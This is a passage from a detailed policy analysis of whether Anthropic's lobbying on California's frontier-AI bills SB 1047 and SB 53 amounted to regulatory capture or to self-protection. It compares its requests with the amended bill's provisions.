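Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, which cited Bloomberg, he said Anthropic agreed closely with the administration in many areas. His response addressed the suggestion that Anthropic was a political opponent, but not the economic charge.

Amodei (2025) answered the economic charge on 21 October, a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and wrote that Anthropic had supported this exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. As in 2024, he preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for Congress. He also defended Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban on state laws, which the Senate had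 voted down 99–1.

Amodei's best point is the exemption for smaller companies. A company that wanted to crush small competitors with paperwork would be unlikely to propose exempting them from it. He overstated the exemption, because SB 53 also requires frontier developers below the revenue threshold to report critical safety incidents. But the requirement he was discussing, to publish a safety plan, applies only to developers above the threshold.

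An exemption for small companies does not by itself show that a law is free of capture. Stigler noticed that small firms often get more favourable treatment from regulation than their economic weight would suggest, because politicians care about them. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 percent, but Stigler still thought the quotas served the oil industry. Anthropic's position is stronger if it asked for the exemption before anyone forced it to, but the evidence for that is Amodei's own statement.

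Amodei also argued that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. That argument applies to startups that build products on Claude, but not to those that want to train a competing model or that build on a free open model instead. In Stigler's terms, the first group are complements to Anthropic's business and the others are substitutes. A company could want its complements to flourish and still hope that regulation will eliminate its substitutes.

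Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had taken Anthropic's side. His support shows that investors disagreed about Anthropic, but it is not evidence of how either bill would have affected competition.

### Which companies the bills covered

A rule cannot keep a company out of a market if it does not apply to that company. SB 1047 would probably have covered no model that existed in 2024. Only a handful of companies could then consider spending $100 million on computing for a single new model, though the number would have grown. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations without the $100 million minimum, but applies its heaviest duties only to companies above the revenue threshold.

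CCIA, a technology trade association, criticised SB 53 and New York's bill but accepted that both focused on the most powerful AI systems. It objected to how the bills would treat the developers of those systems. For example, it argued that the compulsory independent audits some legislators wanted in New York would add inflexible costs without making anyone safer.

A growing startup could still have come under either bill. SB 1047 would have covered it once it trained a model above both thresholds, even if it had no revenue, which would have been a real burden for a young laboratory with rich investors and few customers. SB 53 is much gentler, because such a company can train a frontier model and avoid the full set of duties until its revenue passes $500 million. This company is the kind of new competitor that, under the capture reading, Anthropic wanted to stop.

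Successful AI companies can pass that revenue threshold quickly. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. But a company that has passed the threshold can afford to hire people to write a safety plan.

Thresholds can also become outdated. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition puts unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. As computing gets cheaper, companies far from the frontier will be able to afford 10^26 operations. SB 1047's dollar threshold would have protected those companies. SB 53's revenue threshold protects them from the heaviest duties, but not from all duties.

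### A company that fine-tunes an open model

A smaller company was most likely to come under SB 1047 through fine-tuning. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the July text's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million. A three-person startup would not have come close to spending that much, but a well-funded company adapting an open model might have.

Anthropic asked for a different threshold, the greater of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost. A rough comparison at the same computing prices shows that the effect would have depended on the original model.

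| Cost of the original model | Threshold in the July text | Anthropic's threshold | Who would have had more duties under Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | About $30 million | $10 million | The company doing the fine-tuning |
| $300 million | About $30 million | $30 million | No difference |
| $1 billion | About $30 million | $100 million | The original developer |

Anthropic was asking for a lower threshold for the cheapest covered models and a higher one for very expensive models. The lower threshold is one of the things the charge of regulatory capture would lead us to expect. Under it, a company that spent $15 million adapting one of the cheapest covered models would have taken on duties that the July text left with the original developer.

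The comparison also changes as computing gets cheaper. Once 10^26 operations cost less than about $33 million, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million, and Anthropic's version would be the more lenient one for every covered model. A threshold in dollars would have been easier on small companies in the long run. Anthropic's request does not look like part of a consistent plan to hurt them, although some would have been worse off at first.

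### How much compliance might cost

The size of the burden depends on how much a developer would have to spend. A hypothetical $5 million a year might pay for ten specialists and some outside testing. A developer that trains one large model a year would spend all of it on that model.

| Developer | Compared with | Share taken by $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Just above SB 1047's floor | $100 million of computing for training | 5 percent |
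| Training a much larger model | $1 billion of computing for training | 0.5 percent |
| Just above SB 53's revenue line | $500 million of revenue | 1 percent |
| Anthropic in October 2025 | $7 billion of annualised revenue | 0.07 percent |

A fixed cost would therefore favour the largest developers under both bills. Under SB 1047, a developer just above the $100 million floor would have paid ten times as much, relative to its spending on computing, as one that spent $1 billion. But an extra 5 percent is unlikely to decide whether a company that can spend $100 million on computing enters the market. The cost would have to be several times higher to be a serious barrier. Under SB 53, it would have to reach $50 million to equal a tenth of the revenue of the smallest company subject to all the bill's duties.

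The costs of SB 1047 could have been higher than this suggests, because a developer that did not know what "reasonable assurance" meant might have delayed a release or hired many more lawyers. A large company can survive a six-month delay more easily than a startup that is running out of money.

This makes Anthropic's July requests hard to reconcile with the charge. It asked for less detailed tests, more time to report incidents, less enforcement before harm occurred, and the removal of the Frontier Model Division, which would have charged fees. Each change would have reduced fixed costs or uncertainty, helping Anthropic but helping a smaller covered developer more in proportion to its size. A company that wanted to use compliance costs against its rivals should have tried to keep the original provisions.

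One of Anthropic's requests, to remove the rules on uniform pricing for computing power and models, does fit the charge of regulatory capture. Such rules can stop a large supplier from giving favoured customers better terms, so they might have helped small buyers. Anthropic said the rules did little to prevent catastrophes, which is also true.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. His judgement is about the type of rule, and a sound type of rule can still cost too much. But the institute, which published Yandle's article in 1983, remains a leading voice for free markets, and one would expect it to object if the laws were obviously a device for protecting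 large companies.

### Closed models against open ones

The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible if the intended targets are open models, whatever the size of the companies that make them. Anthropic sells access to Claude and does not release its weights. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, which reduced what other companies could charge. In this version of the theory, Anthropic supports regulation to limit competition from open models.

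SB 1047 would have been harder on developers of open models, who would have been responsible for many modified copies that they could not withdraw or correct. Anthropic's proposed liability rule could have had a similar effect, because it covered attacks by third parties, who can do more with an open model.

Anthropic continued to support rules that cover open models. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei called in July 2026 for compulsory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, with an exemption for less capable models from startups and universities. Open and closed models would face the same test, but a cautious regulator might well demand more of open developers because they cannot withdraw a released model that turns out to be dangerous.

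But this is also the main safety argument for such rules. If a model can help people make biological weapons, it matters a great deal whether the developer can withdraw it. Someone sincerely worried about catastrophes and someone who wanted to hurt Meta could therefore propose the same rule, so we can't infer the motive from the rule alone.

Anthropic's other requests in 2024 are more informative, and they do not look like an attack on open models, because they would have made the July text easier on Meta. Narrower enforcement before harm occurred would have helped Meta as well as Anthropic. For a $100 million model, the lower fine-tuning threshold would have freed the original developer sooner from responsibility for other people's changes.

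### What the opposition of larger companies shows

Google and Meta raised concerns about SB 1047, and OpenAI opposed it. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 openly. Google, Meta and OpenAI could afford compliance at least as easily as Anthropic could, and they employ many people to work out how a bill would affect them. If SB 1047 had mainly protected large companies from small ones, they should have been pleased with it. Their reaction is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge.

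It is weaker evidence against the others. The railways' rules hurt truck companies, who presumably disliked them, and Meta's opposition is what one would expect if a bill favoured closed models. A law that requires safety plans also costs less for a developer that already has a good plan than for one without, even if both are rich. Anthropic might therefore have gained on its larger rivals while still spending something to comply.

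Companies may also oppose a bill for reasons other than its cost to them. OpenAI said it wanted federal regulation, and a company might fight a mild state law because it fears that stricter ones will follow. MultiState reports that OpenAI has since endorsed the approach shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard. Its opposition in 2024 and its later support would point to opposite conclusions about whether such laws hurt large companies, so neither is likely to be strong evidence of who benefits.

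Opponents of regulation disagree about what it would do to the companies that request it. When Amodei and the heads of other AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them, WLRN reported. Sacks thought the same companies were trying to form a cartel. Both could be right, since light rules might protect the leading companies and severe ones might ruin them. The companies' request alone doesn't show which effect regulation would have.

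### What it would take to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both of Harvard University, edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* because they thought scholars and commentators alleged capture far too easily. They define it as regulation being directed repeatedly or consistently away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To show this, they argue, an accuser needs three things:

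1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
3. action by the industry, with the intent to cause the shift, that was effective enough to explain a good part of it

Showing that a company benefits from a regulation is not enough to prove capture. Nearly every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, called this the danger of tautology. Stigler, by contrast, thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic is over this kind of inference, because its accusers mostly infer its motive from who would gain.

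The first requirement is difficult to meet for SB 1047. Carpenter and Moss allow the public interest to mean either what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or what a cost-benefit analysis would recommend. California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins and the governor vetoed it, so the democratic answer is unclear. A cost-benefit analysis would need the probability of an AI catastrophe, on which experts disagree enormously. Neither Sacks's post nor Erickson's column sets out either benchmark. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will see almost any safety law as serving some private interest, but they would still have to show that the risk is negligible.

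The second requires comparing the policy with what it would have been without the company's influence. In 2024 Anthropic pushed for lighter duties in SB 1047, which could still have been bad for the public. Carpenter and Moss distinguish capture that reduces competition from "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that bind it. Corrosive capture is much closer to the self-protection reading than to Sacks's accusation.

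On the third point, nobody disputes that Anthropic acted. It wrote letters, Wiener used some of its suggestions, and Amodei says it helped shape the exemption in SB 53. Its intent is disputed, and Sacks and Erickson cite no document in which Anthropic says it wants to weaken competitors. Erickson's evidence about Anthropic's investors shows a possible route of influence, but it matters less because he doesn't connect their money to either California bill.

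Erickson does not mention a similar piece of evidence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of three leaders of the working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group's work influenced SB 53. Cuéllar also co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026) with Ziosi, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should put the law into practice. Anthropic has since announced that he will be its first Chief Global Affairs Officer. Carpenter and Moss discuss a comparable case, in which a member of the Federal Communications Commission took a senior job at a company it regulated after a series of decisions that had pleased the industry. They thought capture was plausible there but far from proven. They write that if a son quarrels with his father days before the father's murder, the police should take an interest in the son, but a court should not convict him on the quarrel alone.

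A fairer test is to predict what a company seeking regulatory capture would request, then compare that with what Anthropic requested. The theory suggests such a company would request three things.

A company seeking regulatory capture would want rules that burden its rivals more than itself, such as high fixed costs for small developers or strict duties for developers of open models. Anthropic's proposed liability rule might have hurt open developers, but most of its July requests would have lowered costs for everyone the bill covered.

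A company seeking regulatory capture would want an agency it could influence. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railways could use it and it would come to share their views. Historians have quoted the letter ever since, although Carpenter and Moss note that it only records one man's prediction. Anthropic asked lawmakers not to create the Frontier Model Division, which would have been an obvious target for this strategy. The agency would have been new and would have needed technical advice that few people outside the leading companies could have given.

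A company seeking regulatory capture would want low thresholds, so that the rules covered competitors before those competitors became dangerous. Anthropic accepted the $100 million floor and wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold for covered models. According to Amodei, Anthropic later helped exempt smaller companies from SB 53. Its fine-tuning request for the cheapest covered models is the exception to this pattern.

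If asking for an agency and asking for its removal both count as signs of capture, nothing Anthropic could have written to lawmakers would have counted against the charge. A determined accuser could reason this way, arguing that perhaps Anthropic opposed the agency because it did not yet expect to control it, and supported the exemptions because they made the law look harmless.

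## The charge that Anthropic weakened SB 1047 to protect itself

Many people who worry about AI catastrophes made the opposite complaint. They thought SB 1047's enforcement powers were its most useful part, and that Anthropic had used its reputation for caution to get them removed. On the self-protection reading, Anthropic wanted a weaker bill because it would have been subject to those powers itself, and any effect on its rivals was incidental.

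### The case against Anthropic

The charge depends on Anthropic's unusual standing with lawmakers, who could attribute an objection from Google or Meta to commercial interest but had more reason to listen when Anthropic, which had warned about these risks for years, said the bill's enforcement went too far. After the August amendments, Wiener said he believed he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* credited Anthropic with the most important change, which stopped the Attorney General from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

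Bruna de Castro e Silva of Saidot, which sells AI governance software, told ITPro that companies like Anthropic had played "a significant role in watering down these regulations". She thought the amended bill dealt with safety only after damage had occurred. That is an exaggeration, since Amodei was still complaining that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm, but she was right that the amendments moved the bill in that direction.

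Anthropic's earlier position makes the charge more serious. In July 2023 Amodei asked the US Senate for a law that would require testing and audits at regular points during training and make models meet set standards before release. In July 2024 Anthropic told California that nobody yet knew which practices worked, so the state should not enforce the content of safety plans. Even less was known in 2023, so this argument would have applied more strongly to the law Amodei wanted. Anthropic could reply that it trusted federal experts more than a new state office, but its main argument was that the science was immature, which would be a problem for any regulator.

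*Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a request-by-request review on the forum LessWrong, concluded that Anthropic's requested changes were not what one would expect from a company mainly concerned with preventing human extinction. Lawsuits before harm occurs, repeatable tests and broad whistleblower protection all make more sense if the aim is to prevent an irrecoverable disaster. However, the reviewer was unsure whether the bill would do more good than harm, and agreed with Anthropic that its rules on uniform pricing should be removed.

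The review is most damaging to Anthropic on whistleblower protections. The July text protected employees who told the Attorney General that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Anthropic wanted to protect only reports of false statements or breaches of the safety plan, because it feared that employees would leak trade secrets with little justification. But it also wanted each company to decide what its plan contained, so an employee of a company with a weak plan might have seen something dangerous and had no breach to report. Anthropic said it did not want to limit California's existing whistleblower law, but that law mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

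Anthropic also had investors to consider. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) pointed out that Anthropic had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon, and quoted Jack Clark's remark from the previous year that corporate incentives are "horrendously warped, including ours". Both investors rent out computing power, and Anthropic asked lawmakers to delete the requirement that cloud providers check their customers, saying it duplicated federal rules. The LessWrong reviewer accepted this argument only if the federal rules did not rest on an executive order that the next president could repeal. Republicans had already promised to reverse President Biden's order on AI.

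### A late letter with many conditions

Critics also objected to how Anthropic negotiated. It sent its July letter to the last committee that would consider the bill, two months after the Senate had passed it and about five weeks before the session ended. A demand that late leaves a bill's author little time to look for another compromise.

Part of the delay has an innocent explanation. Lawmakers had revised the enforcement clause on 3 July, so some of the text that Anthropic criticised was less than three weeks old. But the Frontier Model Division was already in the June version, and Anthropic could have objected to it publicly before the Senate voted or soon afterwards.

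One anonymous researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that their safety colleagues seemed broadly supportive of the bill and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Lovely also cited a Vox report that the letter had disappointed safety groups, which had expected Anthropic to welcome oversight.

Anthropic also set demanding conditions, promising support only if it got every change it wanted, from abolishing a proposed state agency to deleting the word "perjury". Wiener therefore could not know whether a partial deal would win Anthropic's backing, or which changes such a deal would need to include. A company keen to see the bill pass would have told him which changes mattered most. Anthropic called some of its requests minor, but its promise depended on those as well.

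### Whether the August letter was an endorsement

In his August letter, Amodei neither said that Anthropic supported the bill nor asked Newsom to sign it. The subject line was only "SB 1047 (Wiener)", whereas the July letter's had included "SUPPORT IF AMENDED". Guides to lobbying in California advise organisations to put their position in the subject line because officials sort letters that way.

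Some readers took the letter as support anyway. The trade publication Campus Technology titled its 2024 article *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*. Scott Alexander wrote in a retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Anthropic had "dithered" over an earlier version but ultimately came out in support. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Clark had called the bill "a promising first step".

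Some critics think the ambiguity was deliberate, so that Anthropic could tell Amazon it had never supported the bill and tell its own employees that it had. But anyone at either company could read the letter, and it spends several paragraphs on the bill's remaining problems, so a hedged conclusion fits. Anthropic had not broken its July promise either, because lawmakers had not made all the changes it requested. A narrower but fair criticism is that Anthropic thought the bill was probably worth having and knew how to register formal support, but chose not to.

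### Claims about private lobbying

The most serious allegations are about what Anthropic did in private, and the evidence for them is much weaker. Critics have claimed that its leaders first told staff a patchwork of state laws would be terrible and softened their position only after staff pushed back, and that the company kept trying to kill the bill. These claims come from unnamed people, and the critics have published no supporting documents. An Anthropic employee has publicly denied both that the company tried to kill the bill and that it behaved better than its competitors only because of internal pressure. The employee has an obvious interest in defending the company, and outsiders cannot check either account. Another critic wrote that people in Washington and Europe had described Anthropic as more hostile to regulation in private than in public, but that none would go on the record.

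Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, accused Anthropic of "a cynical procedural move". The complaint was that its amendments covered so many subjects that every committee might get another chance to kill the bill. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier AI safety. The outcome doesn't show what Anthropic intended, but the feared delay did not happen. The full Assembly passed the amended bill 13 days after the Appropriations Committee did.

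Anthropic's membership of TechNet is better documented. Lovely reported that this trade group opposed the bill and that its members included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic therefore belonged to a group campaigning against a bill that Anthropic said it wanted to improve. But TechNet also represented Amazon, Apple and Meta, and membership alone does not show that Anthropic approved of the group's position.

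In its July letter, Anthropic supported requiring companies to write safety plans and accepted some state action before harm occurred. Some critics have misdescribed this record too, claiming that Anthropic opposed mandatory plans and all enforcement before harm.

### What Wiener and other developers did

The best-known reply to the charge is that Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable". He had written the bill and had no interest in weakening it for Anthropic's sake. But he had told Lovely that, although his team liked the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals, he was reluctant to fully embrace the shift away from pre-harm enforcement. He then accepted a good part of that shift. Legislators who still need votes usually praise a compromise, so his statement is weak evidence that he thought this change improved the bill.

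Comparing Anthropic with the other large developers provides a stronger defence against the charge. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed or criticised the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that a Meta representative called it "a really hard bill to red line and fix", while Anthropic had sent lawmakers seven pages of proposed fixes. The surest way for a company to avoid new duties was to help defeat the bill, but Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, at a time when OpenAI was publicly opposing it. A company that cared only about its legal exposure would not have sent that letter, although one that also cared about its reputation with safety-minded employees might have.

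Other developers did endorse the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, endorsed it just before the Assembly vote, Fortune (2024) reported, though he described it as a "tough call". The bill had already been amended, so he was backing the weaker version. Imbue, a smaller company that thought it might one day train a covered model, also wrote in support. The campaign page *Support for SB 1047* quotes its view that developers can adopt robust safety practices and remain competitive. Imbue was probably much further than Anthropic from having to comply.

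### Whether the changes helped the bill

Anthropic suggested in July that its amendments could broaden support for the bill. The employee who denied the private allegations later argued, similarly, that Anthropic had tried to replace a strong bill that could not succeed with a weaker one that could.

The Senate votes do not support this. Senators passed the original bill 32–1 in May and accepted the amended one 29–9 in August. Lobbying against the bill had grown between the votes, so the amendments may have limited the losses, but they did not win over its main opponents. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that lawmakers had added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems". Former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed also opposed the bill.

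The Assembly vote was closer than the 49–15 tally suggests. A bill needs 41 votes from the chamber's 80 members, however many abstain, so SB 1047 had eight to spare. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that the bill had "squeaked by". The amendments saved the bill in the Assembly if at least nine of those 49 members would have refused to vote for the July text. There is no way to know whether they would have, because the Assembly never voted on that text.

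Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. KQED reported that his veto message criticised its focus on the largest models. Anthropic's main requests did not address that objection, and one would have let the state narrow the bill's coverage further. The concessions on enforcement therefore did not lead to a law in 2024, although nobody could have been sure of that in July.

A formal endorsement from Anthropic probably would not have changed Newsom's decision either. It might have given him some political cover against the Democrats who wanted a veto, but it would not have addressed his stated reason for the veto. Anthropic can fairly say that its hedging did not cause the veto, but that is a poor excuse for not trying harder, given how urgent it said regulation was.

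### What a company protecting itself would ask for

If Anthropic was protecting itself, we would expect it to have sought milder penalties, fewer situations in which the state could act against it, and less scrutiny from regulators and its own employees, even where these changes also helped its competitors. This is the main difference from the regulatory capture explanation, under which Anthropic would have accepted burdens that hurt its rivals more.

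| Anthropic's request | Capture reading | Self-protection reading | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less enforcement before harm | Unexpected, because it also helps rivals | Expected | Nobody knows the best practices yet |
| No Frontier Model Division | Unexpected, because Anthropic might have influenced it | Expected | Vague mandate and no first-hand experience |
| Narrower whistleblower protection | No clear prediction | Expected | Fewer leaks on weak grounds |
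| No customer checks by cloud providers | No clear prediction | Expected if it was protecting its investors | Duplicates federal rules |
| No rules on uniform pricing | Expected | Expected | Unrelated to catastrophic risk |
| Liability if a poor safety plan contributes to a catastrophe | Expected if it hurts open developers | Unexpected | Gives companies a reason to write good plans |

Self-protection explains Anthropic's July letter better than regulatory capture does, but Anthropic's stated argument explains it nearly as well. A company that believed nobody could yet write good rules would ask for most of the same deletions as a company that just disliked being regulated.

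Anthropic's liability proposal is modest evidence against the charge that it was protecting itself, because a company trying to limit its exposure would not volunteer for more. The evidence is only modest because the proposed wording was mild. The quality of a developer's safety plan would have been "a factor" in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care, so a good plan could have helped a defendant as easily as a bad one could have hurt it. Anthropic said its own plan was the first in the industry, and California's negligence law already applied to the company. But the proposal would also have made it harder for a developer to blame someone else for a catastrophe, and a company thinking only of itself would have left that out.

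Anthropic's later behaviour is a better test of the charge. If Amodei meant it when he told Newsom that prescriptive rules could make sense within a few years, Anthropic should have become more willing to accept them as the science improved, whereas a company protecting itself would keep finding reasons to wait.

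## What the August 2024 amendments changed

Critics and defenders of Anthropic both tend to describe the August amendments loosely. For example, the Attorney General could still sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, although Silicon Republic reported otherwise. Even the new limits on penalties did not make them conditional on a catastrophe. The details matter for judging Anthropic because, on one important point, lawmakers weakened the bill more than the company had asked them to.

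This section compares the bill as it stood on 3 July, Anthropic's requests of 23 July, and the enrolled bill, the final version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the main amendments on 15 August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists an amended version on 19 August and another on 22 August, the day after Amodei wrote to Newsom. The last round of changes removed none of the provisions he had complained about.

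### Request by request

The enrolled text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). In the table, "granted" means this text did what Anthropic wanted, even if lawmakers added something of their own.

| Subject | July text | Anthropic's request | Enrolled bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties before harm | Available | Only for a missing, unpublished or unimplemented plan, false statements, or imminent catastrophic risk | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Partly granted |
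| Frontier Model Division | New state office | Abolish it | Abolished, but an existing agency takes over its main powers | Partly granted |
| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" | No state standard for the content | "Reasonable care" | Partly granted |
| Quality of the plan in court | No list of factors | A factor in judging reasonable care | One of four factors | Granted |
| Perjury | Certificates under penalty of perjury | Remove | Removed | Granted |
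| Uniform pricing | Required | Remove | Removed | Granted |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Required | Remove | Kept | Refused |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | Refused |
| What whistleblowers can report | Includes unreasonable risks that break no law | Only false statements and breaches of the plan | Still includes unreasonable risks that break no law | Refused |
| Contractors' whistleblowers | Protected | Remove all references to contractors | Protected, with less paperwork for contractors | Partly granted |
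| When a fine-tuned model becomes a new covered model | From 3 × 10^25 operations | $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | From 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million | Partly granted |
| Deletion of a model | A named remedy | "Full securing" instead | Not named | Partly granted |
| Public safety plan | Filed with the Division | Publish a redacted version | Publish a redacted version and send it to the Attorney General | Granted |
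| Repeatable tests | Detailed before training | Less precision | Recorded in detail before release | Partly granted |
| Outside testing of an untested model | Possibly blocked | Clearly allowed | Allowed as "reasonable evaluation" | Granted |
| US military and intelligence operations | Not excluded from critical harm | Exclude | Not excluded | Refused |
| Other grave harms of comparable severity | Included in critical harm | Remove | Included | Refused |

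The amendments fully met five of Anthropic's requests, partly met seven and did not meet five, so Amodei's description of the bill as "halfway" was fair. However, this count gives the request about the word "perjury" the same weight as the one about the whole system of penalties.

Some of the partial concessions were small. The remedies clause no longer mentioned deleting a model, but it let courts order any relief they thought appropriate, possibly including deletion. Contractors no longer needed their own internal whistleblower systems, but the bill still protected their workers, as well as unpaid advisers who assessed critical risks. Lawmakers also accepted Anthropic's point that a developer cannot list every test before a training run that may last months. They instead required the list before release, and they kept the requirement that outsiders be able to repeat the tests.

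The military exclusion failed, although a developer did not have to meet safety duties that strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

For companies adapting the cheapest covered models, the amended fine-tuning rule was more lenient than Anthropic's version because it kept the existing computing threshold, equivalent to roughly $30 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million. The new $10 million floor would have mattered only once computing became much cheaper. For very expensive models, Anthropic's version would still have been more lenient.

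Lawmakers also added the $10 million figure to the definition of the modified copies for which the original developer stayed responsible. Read literally, that definition covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. It would have excluded the cheap modifications that had worried the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, and a court might have read the clause differently.

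### Penalties after harm or imminent risk

Under the enrolled bill, the Attorney General could seek a penalty only if a developer's violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was still 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, but the percentages now applied only to the market price of the computing power used in training. That lowered the maximum for developers that also spent heavily on data.

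The enrolled bill would have allowed penalties for harms that fell short of a "critical harm". If a developer had spent $200 million on computing power for a model, failed to secure the model as the bill required, and thereby enabled a $50,000 theft, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million, though a court might have awarded far less. Anthropic's version would have added liability for a poor plan only after mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, so the enrolled bill was stricter for harms below that level.

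The bill also let the Attorney General seek an injunction over any violation, and this provision did not mention harm. Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar would be high. Calvin was a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and was trying to reassure its opponents. But Amodei, who was urging restraint, called the same power "broad authority" to enforce the entire bill. He was right that the power was broad, since an injunction could have enforced every duty in the bill. The courts never had to decide how much danger the Attorney General would need to prove.

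According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version applied the harm condition to injunctions instead of penalties. Amodei wrote in August that the Attorney General "retains" the power to seek injunctions before harm, so lawmakers may have loosened the rule on injunctions as early as 3 July.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The original standard, "reasonable assurance," required a developer to have grounds for confidence that its model would not be unreasonably dangerous. The amendments replaced it with "reasonable care," which concerns the developer's conduct. If no existing test could show whether a new model would help someone make a virus more dangerous, a developer that ran the best tests available might still have been unable to give reasonable assurance, and on a strict view it could not have begun training. Under the new standard,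 it could go ahead if a careful developer in the same position would have done so.

The enrolled bill listed factors for courts to weigh when judging reasonable care, which it called "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety plan
- how faithfully the developer followed the plan
- whether the plan and its implementation were worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
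- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk of critical harm

The first factor is nearly word for word what Anthropic proposed. The comparison with other developers also resembles Anthropic's idea that companies' published plans would show what counted as reasonable.

The enrolled bill went beyond Anthropic's proposal by applying the reasonable care standard before anything went wrong. A developer's plan had to describe protections that would amount to reasonable care if they worked, so a developer with an inadequate plan broke the law from the start. Anthropic had wanted companies to decide for themselves what their plans contained. The bill also kept its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, however careful the developer had been.

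The bill let the Attorney General recover damages but gave victims no new right to sue. Victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims, in which a published plan would have been useful evidence. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its users. If a group of companies had unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability, a court could make the affiliated companies pay too. That would have helped against a developer that hid its money in another company, but not against one that had too little money.

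### Where the Frontier Model Division's powers went

Lawmakers moved three of the Division's jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency. By the start of 2027 and every year after, the agency would have had to update the computing thresholds, set binding rules for audits, and issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. Developers would have had to consider the guidance, but it would not have been binding.

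Anthropic had proposed giving the agency only the power to raise the threshold for covered models. The enrolled bill also let the agency lower the threshold, but it could not change the $100 million floor, which rose only with inflation.

The amendments removed several of the Division's other jobs. In the June version, it would have reviewed developers' certificates every year, accredited auditors, published anonymised safety reports and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. Under the enrolled bill, developers would have sent their redacted plans and audit reports, compliance statements and incident reports directly to the Attorney General. No state body would have had the job of reviewing them, and the Attorney General would have had to find technical advice elsewhere. This was a drawback of abolishing the Division, and moving its rule-making powers to another agency did not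 make up for it.

Private auditors would have filled part of the gap. Lawmakers brought the first compulsory audits forward from 2028 to 2026 and required developers to publish redacted versions of the reports. Each report would have had to identify any violations the auditor found and assess the developer's internal controls. Developers would have hired their own auditors, giving the auditors a reason to please them. The agency's binding rules were meant to protect auditors' independence, but the first audits could have taken place up to a year before those rules existed.

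Anthropic had not requested any of these changes to audits, or a larger Board of Frontier Models. The Board grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The agency's regulations and guidance needed the Board's approval. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company that the Board regulated, which would have ruled out Anthropic's shareholders.

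The August amendments also narrowed the bill's existing exception for harm from publicly available information, limiting it to information reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. The developer could no longer argue in its defence that an expert might have been able to do the same.

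### Lying about a safety plan

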